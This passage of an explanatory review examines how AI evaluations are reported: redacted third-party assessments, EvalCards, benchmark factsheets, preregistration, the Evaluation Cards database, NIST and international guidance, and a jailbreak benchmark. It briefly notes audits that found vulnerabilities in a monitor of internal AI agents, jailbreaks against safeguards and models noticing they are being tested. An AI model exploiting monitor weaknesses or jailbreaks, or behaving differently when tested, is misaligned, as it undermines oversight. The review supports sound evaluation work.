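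METR's assessment supports part of each argument. Without secure access, the public would not have learned that Anthropic was less certain in its private report than in its public one. But METR also explains that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside scientists could contribute most when evidence is ambiguous in this way, and a trusted summary is then the weakest substitute for the data.

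Anthropic's reason for the redactions is harder to dismiss than ordinary commercial secrecy, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing methods that speed it up could increase the risk. Cotra's first benefit and Anthropic's objection both depend on competitors reading the report. Companies could publish their safety practices in detail and withhold their training methods. Estimates of acceleration are harder to classify, because they measure a risk and may also reveal how far ahead a company is. An overall estimate should usually be safer to publish than the techniques behind the acceleration, so a company that withholds both should give readers a separate reason for each.

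A second evaluator could also examine the redacted evidence and report whether it reached the same conclusion. This would be stronger than an attestation that the evidence exists, without revealing anything more to competitors. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to see METR's full report.

More access does not automatically produce better evidence, a point Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. Since October 2026, six METR employees have had company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, but Anthropic can still require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).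 Outsiders can't repeat METR's main analysis, so for now they have to judge it by METR's expertise and record.

### Company responses and the December deadline

Publication can also show whether a company acts on what evaluators find. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the model's worst-case capabilities. OpenAI says it changed its method in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. Readers can therefore compare the recommendations with what the company did.

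In a later case, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks examining the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. A contract could give evaluators the right to run a second test and publish the result. Two cases can't show how often companies respond, and companies have more reason to publicise the advice they followed than the advice they ignored.

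Outside evaluation is about to become more common. In September 2026, companies including Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December.

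The Accord is voluntary, unlike the laws that require some developers to disclose the role of outside evaluators. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Companies and auditors may therefore sign contracts before they know what the standards are. Auditors will have the most influence over publication before they sign, when they can still insist on the right to disclose redactions, cancelled checks and the terms of their access.

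## Evaluation forms and a shared database of results

Even when a contract lets an evaluator publish everything, readers may struggle to find and compare the details, because evaluators scatter them across papers, blog posts, leaderboards and model reports. Researchers have proposed two remedies: a standard form that evaluators would fill in for each model or benchmark, and a database that would collect what they have already published and mark what is missing.

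### EvalCards, a form for one model's results

Dhar and colleagues followed their review of reporting failures with EvalCards, a short form that brings together all the evaluations of one model. They proposed it in November 2025 with these fields:

- the types of input and output tested, such as text or images
- the languages tested, which may be fewer than the languages in the training data
- for each ability, the benchmark, the metric, the score and the kind of prompt
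- safety tests, in the same format
- risk assessments by outsiders, with the evaluator's name, the risk, the result and a link
- footnotes, for example with links to code

The form does not require developers to run any particular test, because some tests need a lot of computing power. A field without public information gets the entry "N.A." Dhar and colleagues also want developers to link to the card wherever people obtain the model and to name a team that will answer challenges to the card's claims.

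To try out the form, they filled it in for three models using public documents. The table is a shortened version of their card for OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. "Examples" means worked examples included in the prompt.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input and output | Text only |
| Languages | English |
| Knowledge | MMLU 61.3 (no examples), PopQA 23.2 (15 examples), TruthfulQA 56.5 (6 examples) |
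| Reasoning | BBH 51.4 and DROP 60.5 (3 examples each) |
| Mathematics | GSM8K 85.1 (8 examples), MATH 32.5 (4 examples) |
| Following instructions | AlpacaEval 2 29.1 and IFEval 72.3 (no examples) |
| Safety | 80.6, an average over six datasets |
| Outside risk assessment | N.A. |

The card exposes a weakness in the safety result. The developer published only the average over six datasets, 80.6, so Dhar and colleagues could not tell how the model handled any specific risk. The model could have scored about 80 on each dataset, or about 97 on five of them and 0 on the sixth.

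Their card for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 has 13 scores but no metric for any of them, no list of tested languages and no safety results. They could not establish how Google prompted the model, so they put all 13 scores in the column for "alternative prompting". A reader could infer that Google used worked examples. A separate entry for "unknown" would avoid this confusion.

EvalCards also has no dedicated field for the number of questions, the uncertainty of a score, the harness or the date of the run. A developer could complete the card and still omit much of what a reader needs to interpret a score of 83%.

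### Eval Factsheets, a form for one benchmark

In December 2025, researchers at Meta proposed a form for describing evaluation methods rather than models. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) sets out 27 questions in five sections. Many model reports can refer to the same factsheet, so developers would not have to describe a popular benchmark again with every release.

The paper divides the questions into mandatory and recommended ones but does not mark which are which. It states only that the mandatory ones prioritise reproducibility. The table summarises the paper's completed factsheet for HumanEval, a test in which models write short computer programs.

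| Section | What it covers | Entry for HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information | Who made the evaluation, and when | OpenAI, 2021, with links to the paper and code |
| What it evaluates | Purpose, abilities, input and output | Research; solving algorithmic problems; text in, Python functions out |
| How it is structured | Source, size and division of the data | New dataset that does not change; size and division left blank |
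| How it works | Judge, procedure and access to the model | Software runs the model's code against unit tests; needs only the model's output |
| Quality and reliability | Validation, baselines, robustness and limitations | Experienced programmers wrote the problems; Python only; public tests, which risk contamination |

The size entry is blank, even though the limitations section lists HumanEval as having 164 problems. The baselines entry includes the facts that performance varies by model and that prompt formatting affects it by 10%, but no baseline score.

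Two other completed factsheets have similar faults. The ImageNet factsheet classifies the dataset's 14 million images as "large", although the framework has a "very large" category for anything over a million. The factsheet for MT-Bench, a set of 80 fixed questions, describes it as a continuously updated arena, perhaps because it was mixed up with Chatbot Arena. If the people who designed the form make such mistakes, busy benchmark developers probably will too, so somebody needs to check the entries.

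### PREP-Eval, a plan registered before the test

Evaluators usually fill in an EvalCard or a factsheet after they know the results, which leaves room for selective reporting. An evaluator could try several combinations of prompt and temperature, publish only the highest score with its true settings, and complete the EvalCard without making a false statement.

PREP-Eval is a 2025 protocol by María Victoria Carro, Ryan Burnell and colleagues for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. Preregistration means recording a study's plan before seeing its results. If the plan names the prompt, the temperature and the scoring rule, readers can compare it with the published report and question any change.

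Some plans, such as those for tests of dangerous capabilities, are too sensitive to publish in advance. An evaluator can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code computed from its text. When the evaluator later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed.

Preregistration is harder to enforce for AI benchmarks than for medical trials, which take months and involve many people. An evaluator can run a public benchmark privately in an afternoon, pick the settings that give the best results and then register them as the plan. The protocol would work best for tests that an outsider controls, such as those with hidden questions.

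### The burden of filling in forms

The EvalEval Coalition is a network of more than 500 people who study AI evaluation. *Evaluation Cards*, its 2026 paper, makes the main objection to all such forms, that few people fill them in. Checklists take effort, repeat information already in developers' model reports, and produce separate documents that are hard to compare.

Dhar and colleagues' experience supports part of this. They had to search technical reports, blog posts, code repositories and the websites of individual benchmarks, and found the work time-consuming even for an open model. However, they spent most of this effort finding information the developers already had. Someone who has just run a test can write down the prompt and metric in minutes.

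The objection is therefore more about motivation than about time, since no one can reject an AI company's blog post for lacking a form.

### Building a record from published sources

The coalition instead assembles the record from information that is already public. Its website and database, Evaluation Cards, covers thousands of models and is separate from the EvalCards form, although Ruchira Dhar worked on both. It combines two main sources.

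Test results come from Every Eval Ever, a shared database that researchers from IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere launched in February 2026. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes its standard format, whose four blocks cover who produced a result and how, which model they tested, which settings they used, and how to interpret the score. Contributors may leave fields blank. Software converts results from three widely used harnesses and several leaderboards into this format, so contributors don't have to retype them. Nobody can delete a record or quietly overwrite it, and the database keeps both results when two conflict.

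Descriptions of benchmarks come from BenchmarkCards, a template by researchers at IBM and the University of Notre Dame that covers a benchmark's purpose, data, scoring and limitations. A program called Auto-BenchmarkCards gathers text from papers and online repositories, has a language model fill in the template, and checks the card's statements against the sources. This check can catch invented facts, but not whether the card leaves out something important.

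Evaluation Cards combines the two sources. It matches different names for the same model or benchmark, adds details such as a model's release date, and displays the result in a plain-language view or a more technical one.

To decide what the records should contain, the coalition extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers and interviewed potential users. The figures here follow the paper's main text, which lists 12 interviewees and reports 101,955 results in the database as of 4 June 2026. The abstract gives 10 interviews and 101,843 results.

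### One score through five levels

Leaderboards usually show a model, a benchmark and a score, for example GPT-5, MATH and 0.994. Evaluation Cards replaces the benchmark's name with a path of up to five levels, so readers can see exactly what the score measures.

| Level | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that reports several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
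| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | Part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path prevents readers from comparing, say, a score on algebra problems with a score on the whole benchmark. It also helps when a record combines several benchmarks. A record from HELM, a suite of benchmarks from Stanford, lists scores on five benchmarks for one version of GPT-4o, along with their mean, 63.4%. Evaluation Cards uses the path to separate these scores, so that readers can compare the one on the MMLU-Pro benchmark (71.3%) with MMLU-Pro scores from other organisations. It labels the mean as a summary and leaves it out of overall averages, because including it would count the same results twice.

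However, a path does not include the model's settings. *Evaluation Cards* elsewhere gives GPT-5's MATH-500 score from Artificial Analysis as 98.9%, not 99.4%, and its score from another source, LLM Stats, as 84.7%. Different levels of reasoning effort might explain some of these gaps, but a reader would have to look up those levels in the record of each run.

### Four signals

Evaluation Cards then computes four signals that help readers judge a score.

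| Signal | What readers learn | Fields needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record contains the basic settings for repeating the test | Temperature and maximum output length; for tests of agents, also the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits |
| Completeness | How much information the record has about the benchmark | 28 fields, covering matters such as goals, data, scoring and limitations |
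| Provenance | Who reported the score, and which risks are associated with the benchmark | The reporter's relationship to the developer, and risk labels from the benchmark card |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and metric differ widely | At least two scores, with their settings and reporters |

The reproducibility signal is a flag that appears if any required field is blank. It is a weak check, because an ordinary question-and-answer result can avoid the flag even if the prompt, the random seed and the harness version are all missing.

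Completeness is an average over the 28 fields:

$$C(b) = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{f} s(f, b)$$

Here s(f, b) is 1 if the record for benchmark b contains field f and 0 otherwise. For a field with several parts, s(f, b) is the share of those parts that the record contains.

For comparability, the system takes the highest and lowest scores and divides the gap between them by the full range of the metric:

$$\frac{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}{\text{maximum possible} - \text{minimum possible}} > 0.05$$

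On a scale from 0 to 100%, the system flags gaps of more than five percentage points, both between results one organisation obtained with different settings and between results from different organisations.

### What the database contains and lacks

The June 2026 database covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with results from 30 organisations.

| Finding | Counted over |
|---|---|
| 96.5% lack at least one basic setting | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
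| The median completeness is 10.7% | 635 benchmarks |
| 98.2% have a single reporter | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Developers' own results include 0.0% of the basic settings, and outsiders' results 16.6% | 180 pairs that both had reported |

The maximum output length is missing from 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. For agents, the evaluation plan and limits are missing from every combination.

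These figures describe what the database records, which may be less than what evaluators published. A developer may have given the temperature in a footnote that nobody copied into the database. Such gaps could also explain part of the difference between developers and outsiders, because outsiders' results often come from a harness that logs settings automatically, whereas a developer's may come from a table in an announcement. The rate of exactly 100% for agents suggests that the conversion software may not collect those two fields.

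The median for completeness, 10.7%, is even harder to interpret. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a generated benchmark card, so the median benchmark had no card. Its 10.7% corresponds to 3 of 28 fields, about as many as a record contains when it has only the test results.

Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for the 64 with cards and 11% complete for the others. MMLU-Pro had 26 of the 28 fields. *Evaluation Cards* concludes that benchmarks are thinly documented, but the median mainly reflects how many cards the coalition had generated. Running the program on the other 424 benchmarks could raise the median sharply, even if benchmark authors wrote nothing new. The benchmarks that already have cards may be better documented than the rest, so the true level is probably between 11% and 93%.

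The finding on single reporters is more informative, though it also depends on what the database has collected. For GPT-5, the database lists FrontierMath results as coming only from the developer, although Epoch AI runs FrontierMath itself and publishes scores. Popular benchmarks more often have results from several organisations. For example, 41.4% of the models with MMLU-Pro results had scores from at least two.

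Results that only the developer had reported were most common for tests of agents (15.1%) and general ability (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). Many of the safety tests in developers' model reports are private, so nobody else could have contributed results for them. The low figure for safety therefore does not show that outsiders check most safety claims.

### Why scores diverge in 7.2% or 51.9% of cases

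*Evaluation Cards* gives two figures for how often organisations disagree by more than the 5% threshold and presents them as equivalent, although their denominators are very different.

More than one organisation reported results for about 900 pairs of model and benchmark, or 1.8% of all pairs. The organisations disagreed on at least one metric in about 65 of these pairs, which gives the 7.2%. In 181 cases, two or more organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric. They disagreed in 94 of these cases, which gives the 51.9%.

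Those 181 cases can come from at most 181 of the 900 pairs. For the other 700 or more, the database apparently had no two comparable scores, perhaps because one organisation had reported accuracy on the whole test and another on only part of it. The 7.2% in effect counts all of these pairs as agreement. Without them, at least 36% of pairs (65 of 181) would show a disagreement.

The higher figure is therefore the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree. But it is based on very few cases, and people may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the original result.

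The website's page for MMLU-Pro shows how widely reported scores can differ. The model QwQ-32B scored 76.4% according to Artificial Analysis and 12.0% on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. Given its higher score elsewhere, QwQ-32B probably wasn't guessing, and it is more likely that the leaderboard's software failed to read its answers.

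### Matching errors and the fixed threshold

Before comparing two scores, the system has to establish that they are for the same model, benchmark and metric. The coalition checked a random sample of 200 names of each type by hand. The software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If these errors were independent, all three names would be right for about 66% of results. The real share could be higher, because common names are probably easier to match and appear in more results. But the coalition had refined its matching rules on the same data, so new data could produce more errors.

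Matching errors can distort the findings. The software reports a disagreement that does not exist if it treats two benchmarks as one, and misses that two organisations have tested the same model if it splits one benchmark into two. The paper gives "Llama 3.2" as one example of disagreement, with one organisation reporting 20.9% on MMLU-Pro and another 61.8%. But Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, so the two scores may belong to different models.

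The 5% threshold is also the same for tests of every size. AIME 2025, a mathematics test, has 30 questions, so two extra correct answers raise a score by 6.7 points and can trigger a flag by chance. On a test with 10,000 questions, a three-point gap would almost never arise from sampling error, but it does not trigger a flag. Scores of 95% and 99% also count as agreement, even though one model makes five times as many errors. A threshold based on each score's standard error would solve the first two problems, but many records do not include the standard error.

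### Showing gaps without grades

The coalition decided to display missing information without penalising anyone for it, so Evaluation Cards has no letter grades, pass marks or rankings by completeness. Under the principles in the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the coalition never estimates a missing value, shows developers' and outsiders' results separately, and treats a blank field as "a claim not made" rather than an error.

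A total score would encourage developers to fill in the easiest fields, which is a weakness of BetterBench. It could also make a bad test look trustworthy, and *Evaluation Cards* warns that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of quality even without grades. If blank fields were penalized, contributors might withhold old results whose settings nobody recorded.

In practice, the website comes close to grading. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, each model's page has a badge with a percentage, such as "36%, 14 / 39 reported". The guide advises developers to treat a low figure as a backlog rather than a verdict, but customers and journalists may still read it as a verdict.

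A bigger difficulty is that readers cannot tell why a field is blank. The evaluator may never have recorded the setting, may have kept it private, or may have published it where the software did not search. The software may also have attached it to the wrong benchmark. The guide describes an undisclosed detail as a claim "deliberately not made", which is unfair to an evaluator whose information the database has missed. The website could label blank fields "not found", and change the label to "confirmed as undisclosed" only after a person has checked the source.

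Developers can correct a record by submitting a source, and the change appears in the next dated version of the database. This leaves them with some of the work the coalition had wanted to spare them, but checking a few blanks takes less time than filling out a whole form.

A database of published information also cannot replace every form. The coalition deliberately left out decisions that evaluators make before and during a test, because these are rarely published. The database has no structured field for contamination, though the coalition plans to add one. It also has none for who funded a benchmark, so its records would not have revealed the FrontierMath dispute.

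### Use since the launch

Every Eval Ever has attracted contributions and holds about 230,000 results, according to IBM Research, which estimates that repeating them would cost up to $370,000. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to reuse the data. The team repeated some tests from HELM's leaderboard and got mostly matching scores. It traced the differences to faults in the procedure.

Coverage is uneven. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems, and most of the benchmarks in Evaluation Cards are in English. The format also only partly supports tests with images or sound, groups of agents, and votes by human judges. The percentages in Evaluation Cards therefore describe the results people have contributed, and may not hold for AI evaluation in general.

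There is less evidence that developers have changed how they report. IBM Research found that they disclosed the temperature less than 25% of the time and the platform that ran the model 2%. In the June database, no benchmark had a link to a preregistered plan or an entry on whether its makers still maintained it. Evaluation Cards was new then, so these gaps are weak evidence, but they fit the objection that people rarely fill in voluntary fields.

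Forms and databases may eventually be used together. The EvalEval Coalition has adapted Meta's questionnaire into a web tool, *Eval Factsheets*, which checks that users have completed the required fields. Each evaluation in Every Eval Ever is supposed to have a factsheet alongside its results. The coalition also plans to link its records to PREP-Eval and audit cards once people can use them in practice. These links would add some of the information that published results leave out.

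Volunteers maintain Evaluation Cards. If fewer than two active maintainers remain, the project will fix only errors and security problems until it finds more. A regulator or company that depended on the database would have a reason to help pay for it.

### The benchmarks that developers highlight

Better records of published results cannot reveal results that a developer chose not to publish. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined this choice by recording every benchmark in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks it found, 146 (63.2%) were mentioned by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared with only one model.

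Only one organisation has reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so nobody else has confirmed those scores. A separate problem arises when only one developer uses a benchmark. Customers then cannot compare the developer's score with those of competitors, even if the score is correct and the developer has disclosed every setting.

The most widely used benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, but the tenth most frequent appeared in only 24.5%. Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that included it presented it as a test of coding. Others listed it under reasoning or work with agents, and xAI once used the label "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A benchmark card would help because it records what the benchmark was designed to measure.

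Baack and colleagues argue that developers use these benchmarks more as flexible tools for telling a story of progress than as standard measurements. The numbers fit that interpretation, but some of the variety could have more innocent explanations. A model that generates video needs different tests from one that writes code, and older benchmarks lose their value when most models score near the top. The study also left out model cards and technical reports, where developers often publish many more results, so it shows what companies advertise, which may be much less than they disclose.

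Developers kept using Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, after its faults were known. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the test's chemistry and biology questions without images had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the announcements came after that. Evaluation Cards could put a warning about such faults next to every score, if somebody adds it to the benchmark's card.

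Neither EvalCards nor Evaluation Cards requires developers to list every benchmark they ran. EvalCards lets developers include as many results as they want, and Evaluation Cards shows which categories have no results, but when a result is missing, a reader cannot tell whether the developer skipped the test or ran it and left out a score it disliked. A complete list of the benchmarks run on the released model, even without the scores, would let outsiders see which results were missing and run those tests themselves.

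## Guidance from NIST and the international network of AI institutes

Evaluators choose which forms to fill in and where to send their results. Government institutes have begun to write guidance that could give evaluators a common starting point, although it is also voluntary. The most detailed guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards.

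### The US draft on automated benchmarks

On 30 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. CAISI succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, which took part in the joint government test of o1. In an automated evaluation, software grades each answer instead of a person.

NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is mainly for technical staff at AI developers, outside evaluators and organisations that use AI. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST's news list showed no final version as of late November 2026, so the document is apparently still a draft.

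The third part contains three practices, the first of which (Practice 3.1) covers statistics. It separates two sources of variation in a score: a model may answer the same question differently each time, and the questions are only a sample of those the benchmark could have contained. The draft also warns that the statistics may not account for factors that can shift the results, such as prompt format.

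A companion publication from February 2026, NIST AI 800-3, shows why the two sources need separate treatment. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. In the simplest case, with N questions and K runs of each, the standard errors are

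$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}}, \qquad SE_{\text{generalised}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}}$$

Here σ_w² is the average variance between runs of the same question, and σ_b² is the variance in difficulty between questions. Suppose two models both average 83% on 100 questions over five runs. One gets the same 83 questions right every time, and the other has an 83% chance of getting each question right.

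| | Same 83 questions right every time | 83% chance on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of benchmark accuracy | 0 | 1.7 points |
| Standard error of generalised accuracy | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Questions right in all five runs | 83 | About 39 |

A single run was not enough to distinguish these models. A report therefore has to state how many runs the score covers and which kind of accuracy its error bar describes. NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model, that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. On data from 22 models, it measured generalised accuracy more precisely than simpler methods, but it relies on more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose.

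Under Practice 3.2, on sharing details and data, evaluators should consider publishing the result for each question as well as the overall score, which would let readers make the paired comparisons that Miller recommends. The draft also includes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, but classes this as an emerging practice.

Under Practice 3.3, evaluators should qualify their claims. For example, "the model answered 83% of these multiple-choice questions correctly with these settings" is qualified, whereas "the model understands science at graduate level" goes well beyond what the test measured. This practice is the hardest to enforce, because software can check that a report contains a confidence interval but cannot easily detect a conclusion that is too broad.

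CAISI also offers a template for evaluation reports. The AAIMES Network expects evaluators to use such templates more often, but warns that an overly rigid approach could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

NIST cannot require anyone to follow the draft, but customers could. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, to support AI evaluation during procurement. If federal buyers wanted reports that followed the draft, companies would have a commercial reason to write them.

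### Reliability across repeated runs

CAISI did not plan to publish the comments it received, so the public can easily read only those that commenters released themselves. One is Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), in which researchers argue that the draft focuses too much on accuracy and too little on reliability.

The researchers argue that the difference between the two models in the table above matters because users can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails, or fix the fault, but can do neither if it fails unpredictably. They divide reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves consistently, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether it can predict its own failures, and how much harm those failures cause.

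The evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers ran each task five times. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. The newest of these models is now about a year old.

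The Princeton researchers want evaluation reports to include:

- how much the result for each task varies between runs
- how performance changes when evaluators reword the prompt or alter the environment
- the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, as well as the average score
- whether a claim applies to an agent working alone or under human supervision

They also want NIST to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for judging an agent's safety. They analyzed transcripts from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and found that the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. The overall accuracy score would not have shown this.

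The main difficulty with repeated runs is cost, since five runs cost about five times as much as one. The draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Evaluators with small budgets could repeat a random subset of the tasks and report how many they repeated. But there is a strong case for repeating the whole test when an agent can spend money or delete files without approval.

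Reliability depends partly on capability, although the Princeton researchers describe the two as independent. An agent that succeeds at nearly every task can't be very inconsistent, and an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Reliability scores are therefore useful only alongside accuracy. They also depend on a correct answer key. When the researchers removed τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success, because the faulty key had made some correct, confident answers look overconfident.

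### Who is affected by a model's errors

A coalition of 18 civil rights and civil society organisations criticised an earlier stage of the process in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They argue that the most important decision is what to measure. An evaluator could follow every reporting practice without ever testing for discrimination.

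The Alliance had tried out the draft by testing whether several language models showed racial bias when recommending homes to buyers. Existing benchmarks were a poor fit because they were not designed to detect such discrimination. The Alliance therefore wants evaluators to document whether a chosen benchmark can detect differences between groups protected by civil rights law. It also wants them to report results separately by race, sex, religion, disability and other protected characteristics.

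The letter distinguishes between disparate treatment, where a model gives different outputs for otherwise identical inputs about people from different groups, and disparate impact, where outcomes differ between groups. It proposes stricter standards, including monitoring after release, for AI used in areas such as housing, lending, employment and healthcare.

Separate results for each group are less precise than an overall score. With 400 prompts and a 90% success rate, the 95% interval is about ±3 points. If evaluators divide the prompts equally among eight groups, each group's interval is about ±8 points, so a real gap could easily go unnoticed. Using the same prompts for every group, with only the personal details changed, would make the comparison more precise. Evaluators should therefore report how many prompts each group had and whether the prompts matched across groups.

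The Alliance also learned that automated scoring needs human checks. Its staff read the raw data and found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the scoring software had missed. Another problem was that a provider may withdraw the judge model, which would make the test impossible to repeat. Both points support disclosing which judge model an evaluator used and how many of its grades a person checked. The letter gives no figures from the housing test, so it does not show how often the models discriminated.

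Without a final version, nobody can tell which of these comments NIST will accept. The coalition wanted NIST to "require" several of these steps, but voluntary guidance can only recommend them.

### The international network's guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES Network) began in November 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes. Its ten members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK, Japan and Kenya. Members reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing after meeting in December 2025, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In July 2026 the network completed its first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

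The guidance builds on the NIST draft but is specifically for outside evaluators. The table summarises what they should record or report.

| Subject | Details |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the evaluation took place, the exact ability tested and what it excluded |
| Benchmark | What it claims to measure, how accurate that claim is and how it relates to the purpose |
| Elicitation | Settings tried and discarded, with the reason for each change and its effect |
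| Model | Version, provider, temperature and similar settings, and reasoning effort |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on, why, and any attempts to bypass them |
| Scoring | Number of attempts, the metric and how evaluators combined the attempts |
| Runs | Full logs from the model and any AI judge, the exact code version and the purpose of each run |
| Results | Uncertainty, and any remark by the model that it seemed to be in a test |

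Most of these items are for evaluators to document or keep. The guidance explicitly mentions reporting only a few, such as the purpose, reasoning effort, uncertainty and the model's remarks about being tested. An evaluator could therefore follow most of the guidance and publish very little. Good records would still be useful to an auditor who inspected them later, but readers would not benefit until then.

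Adjusting the prompt on the same questions that produce the final result is a common way to inflate a score. To avoid this, the network's section on elicitation recommends dividing a benchmark into three separate sets: 2 to 5 questions for initial exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

This makes the final score fairer but less precise. On a benchmark of 100 questions, the final set might contain 25. If the model answers 21 of them correctly, the Wilson interval runs from about 65% to 94%, compared with 74% to 89% if it answers 83 of all 100 correctly. The score is also hard to compare with published results on the whole benchmark. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of questions matters more. Evaluators should therefore report how many questions were in the final set and how they chose them.

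The network leaves a great deal out of scope:

- building new evaluations and interpreting results
- tests of safeguards
- tests of agents, although many of the practices apply to them too
- expert assessments of specialised abilities
- tests of how a model tends to behave
- uplift studies
- open-world evaluations, an emerging type of test

The document has counterparts to the first two parts of the NIST draft but not to the third. Its advice on reporting is scattered through the sections on design and testing, and because it excludes interpretation, it has no equivalent of NIST's practice on qualified claims. It also covers few of the tests used to make the most serious decisions about AI. These tests often involve agents, safeguards or uplift. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will next work on further guidance,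 particularly on agents.

### What to withhold, and from whom

The Canadian AI Safety Institute addressed part of this gap in the network's companion paper on what evaluators should share. It recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default and disclose at least the purpose and intended context of use, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The network's main guidance does not include conflicts of interest.

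The AAIMES Network paper distinguishes between what the public, trusted bodies and the developer should receive. It also identifies three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold.

| Material | What the public can have | Who else can have the material |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous data, such as questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks | How evaluators built and checked the dataset, with metadata and possibly artificial examples | Vetted recipients with a legitimate need |
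| Methods for getting past a model's safeguards | A general description that does not reveal the methods | The developer, government institutes and similar bodies, through secure channels |
| Test questions that could end up in training data | Part of the dataset | An impartial outside body that keeps the rest and runs tests on it |

The right audience depends on why the material is sensitive. A developer needs to know how an attack works to fix the weakness, so it should usually receive more detail than the public does. But the developer is also the party most able to misuse unpublished test questions, as the FrontierMath dispute showed. Giving developers the most detail in every case would therefore defeat the purpose of a hidden test.

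Holding back a small part of a benchmark may not be enough. Developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training, which could raise scores on the hidden questions too. The paper concludes that only withholding a large share would substantially reduce contamination, but evaluators still disagree about how much. Withholding questions also means fewer people can find mistakes in them, which is a serious drawback given the errors in FrontierMath.

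The paper lets the evaluator decide what to withhold. Unlike STREAM, it does not call for an attestation from someone who has seen the withheld details. An evaluator could at least publicly list what it withheld, why it withheld each item and who has access, without revealing anything dangerous.

### MLCommons and the jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that runs AI benchmarks, faced these choices when it tested how well models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe the test and explain what they withheld.

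They gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, first in plain form and then as jailbreaks. The main measure is the resilience gap:

$$RG = NVR_{\text{baseline}} - NVR_{\text{attack}}$$

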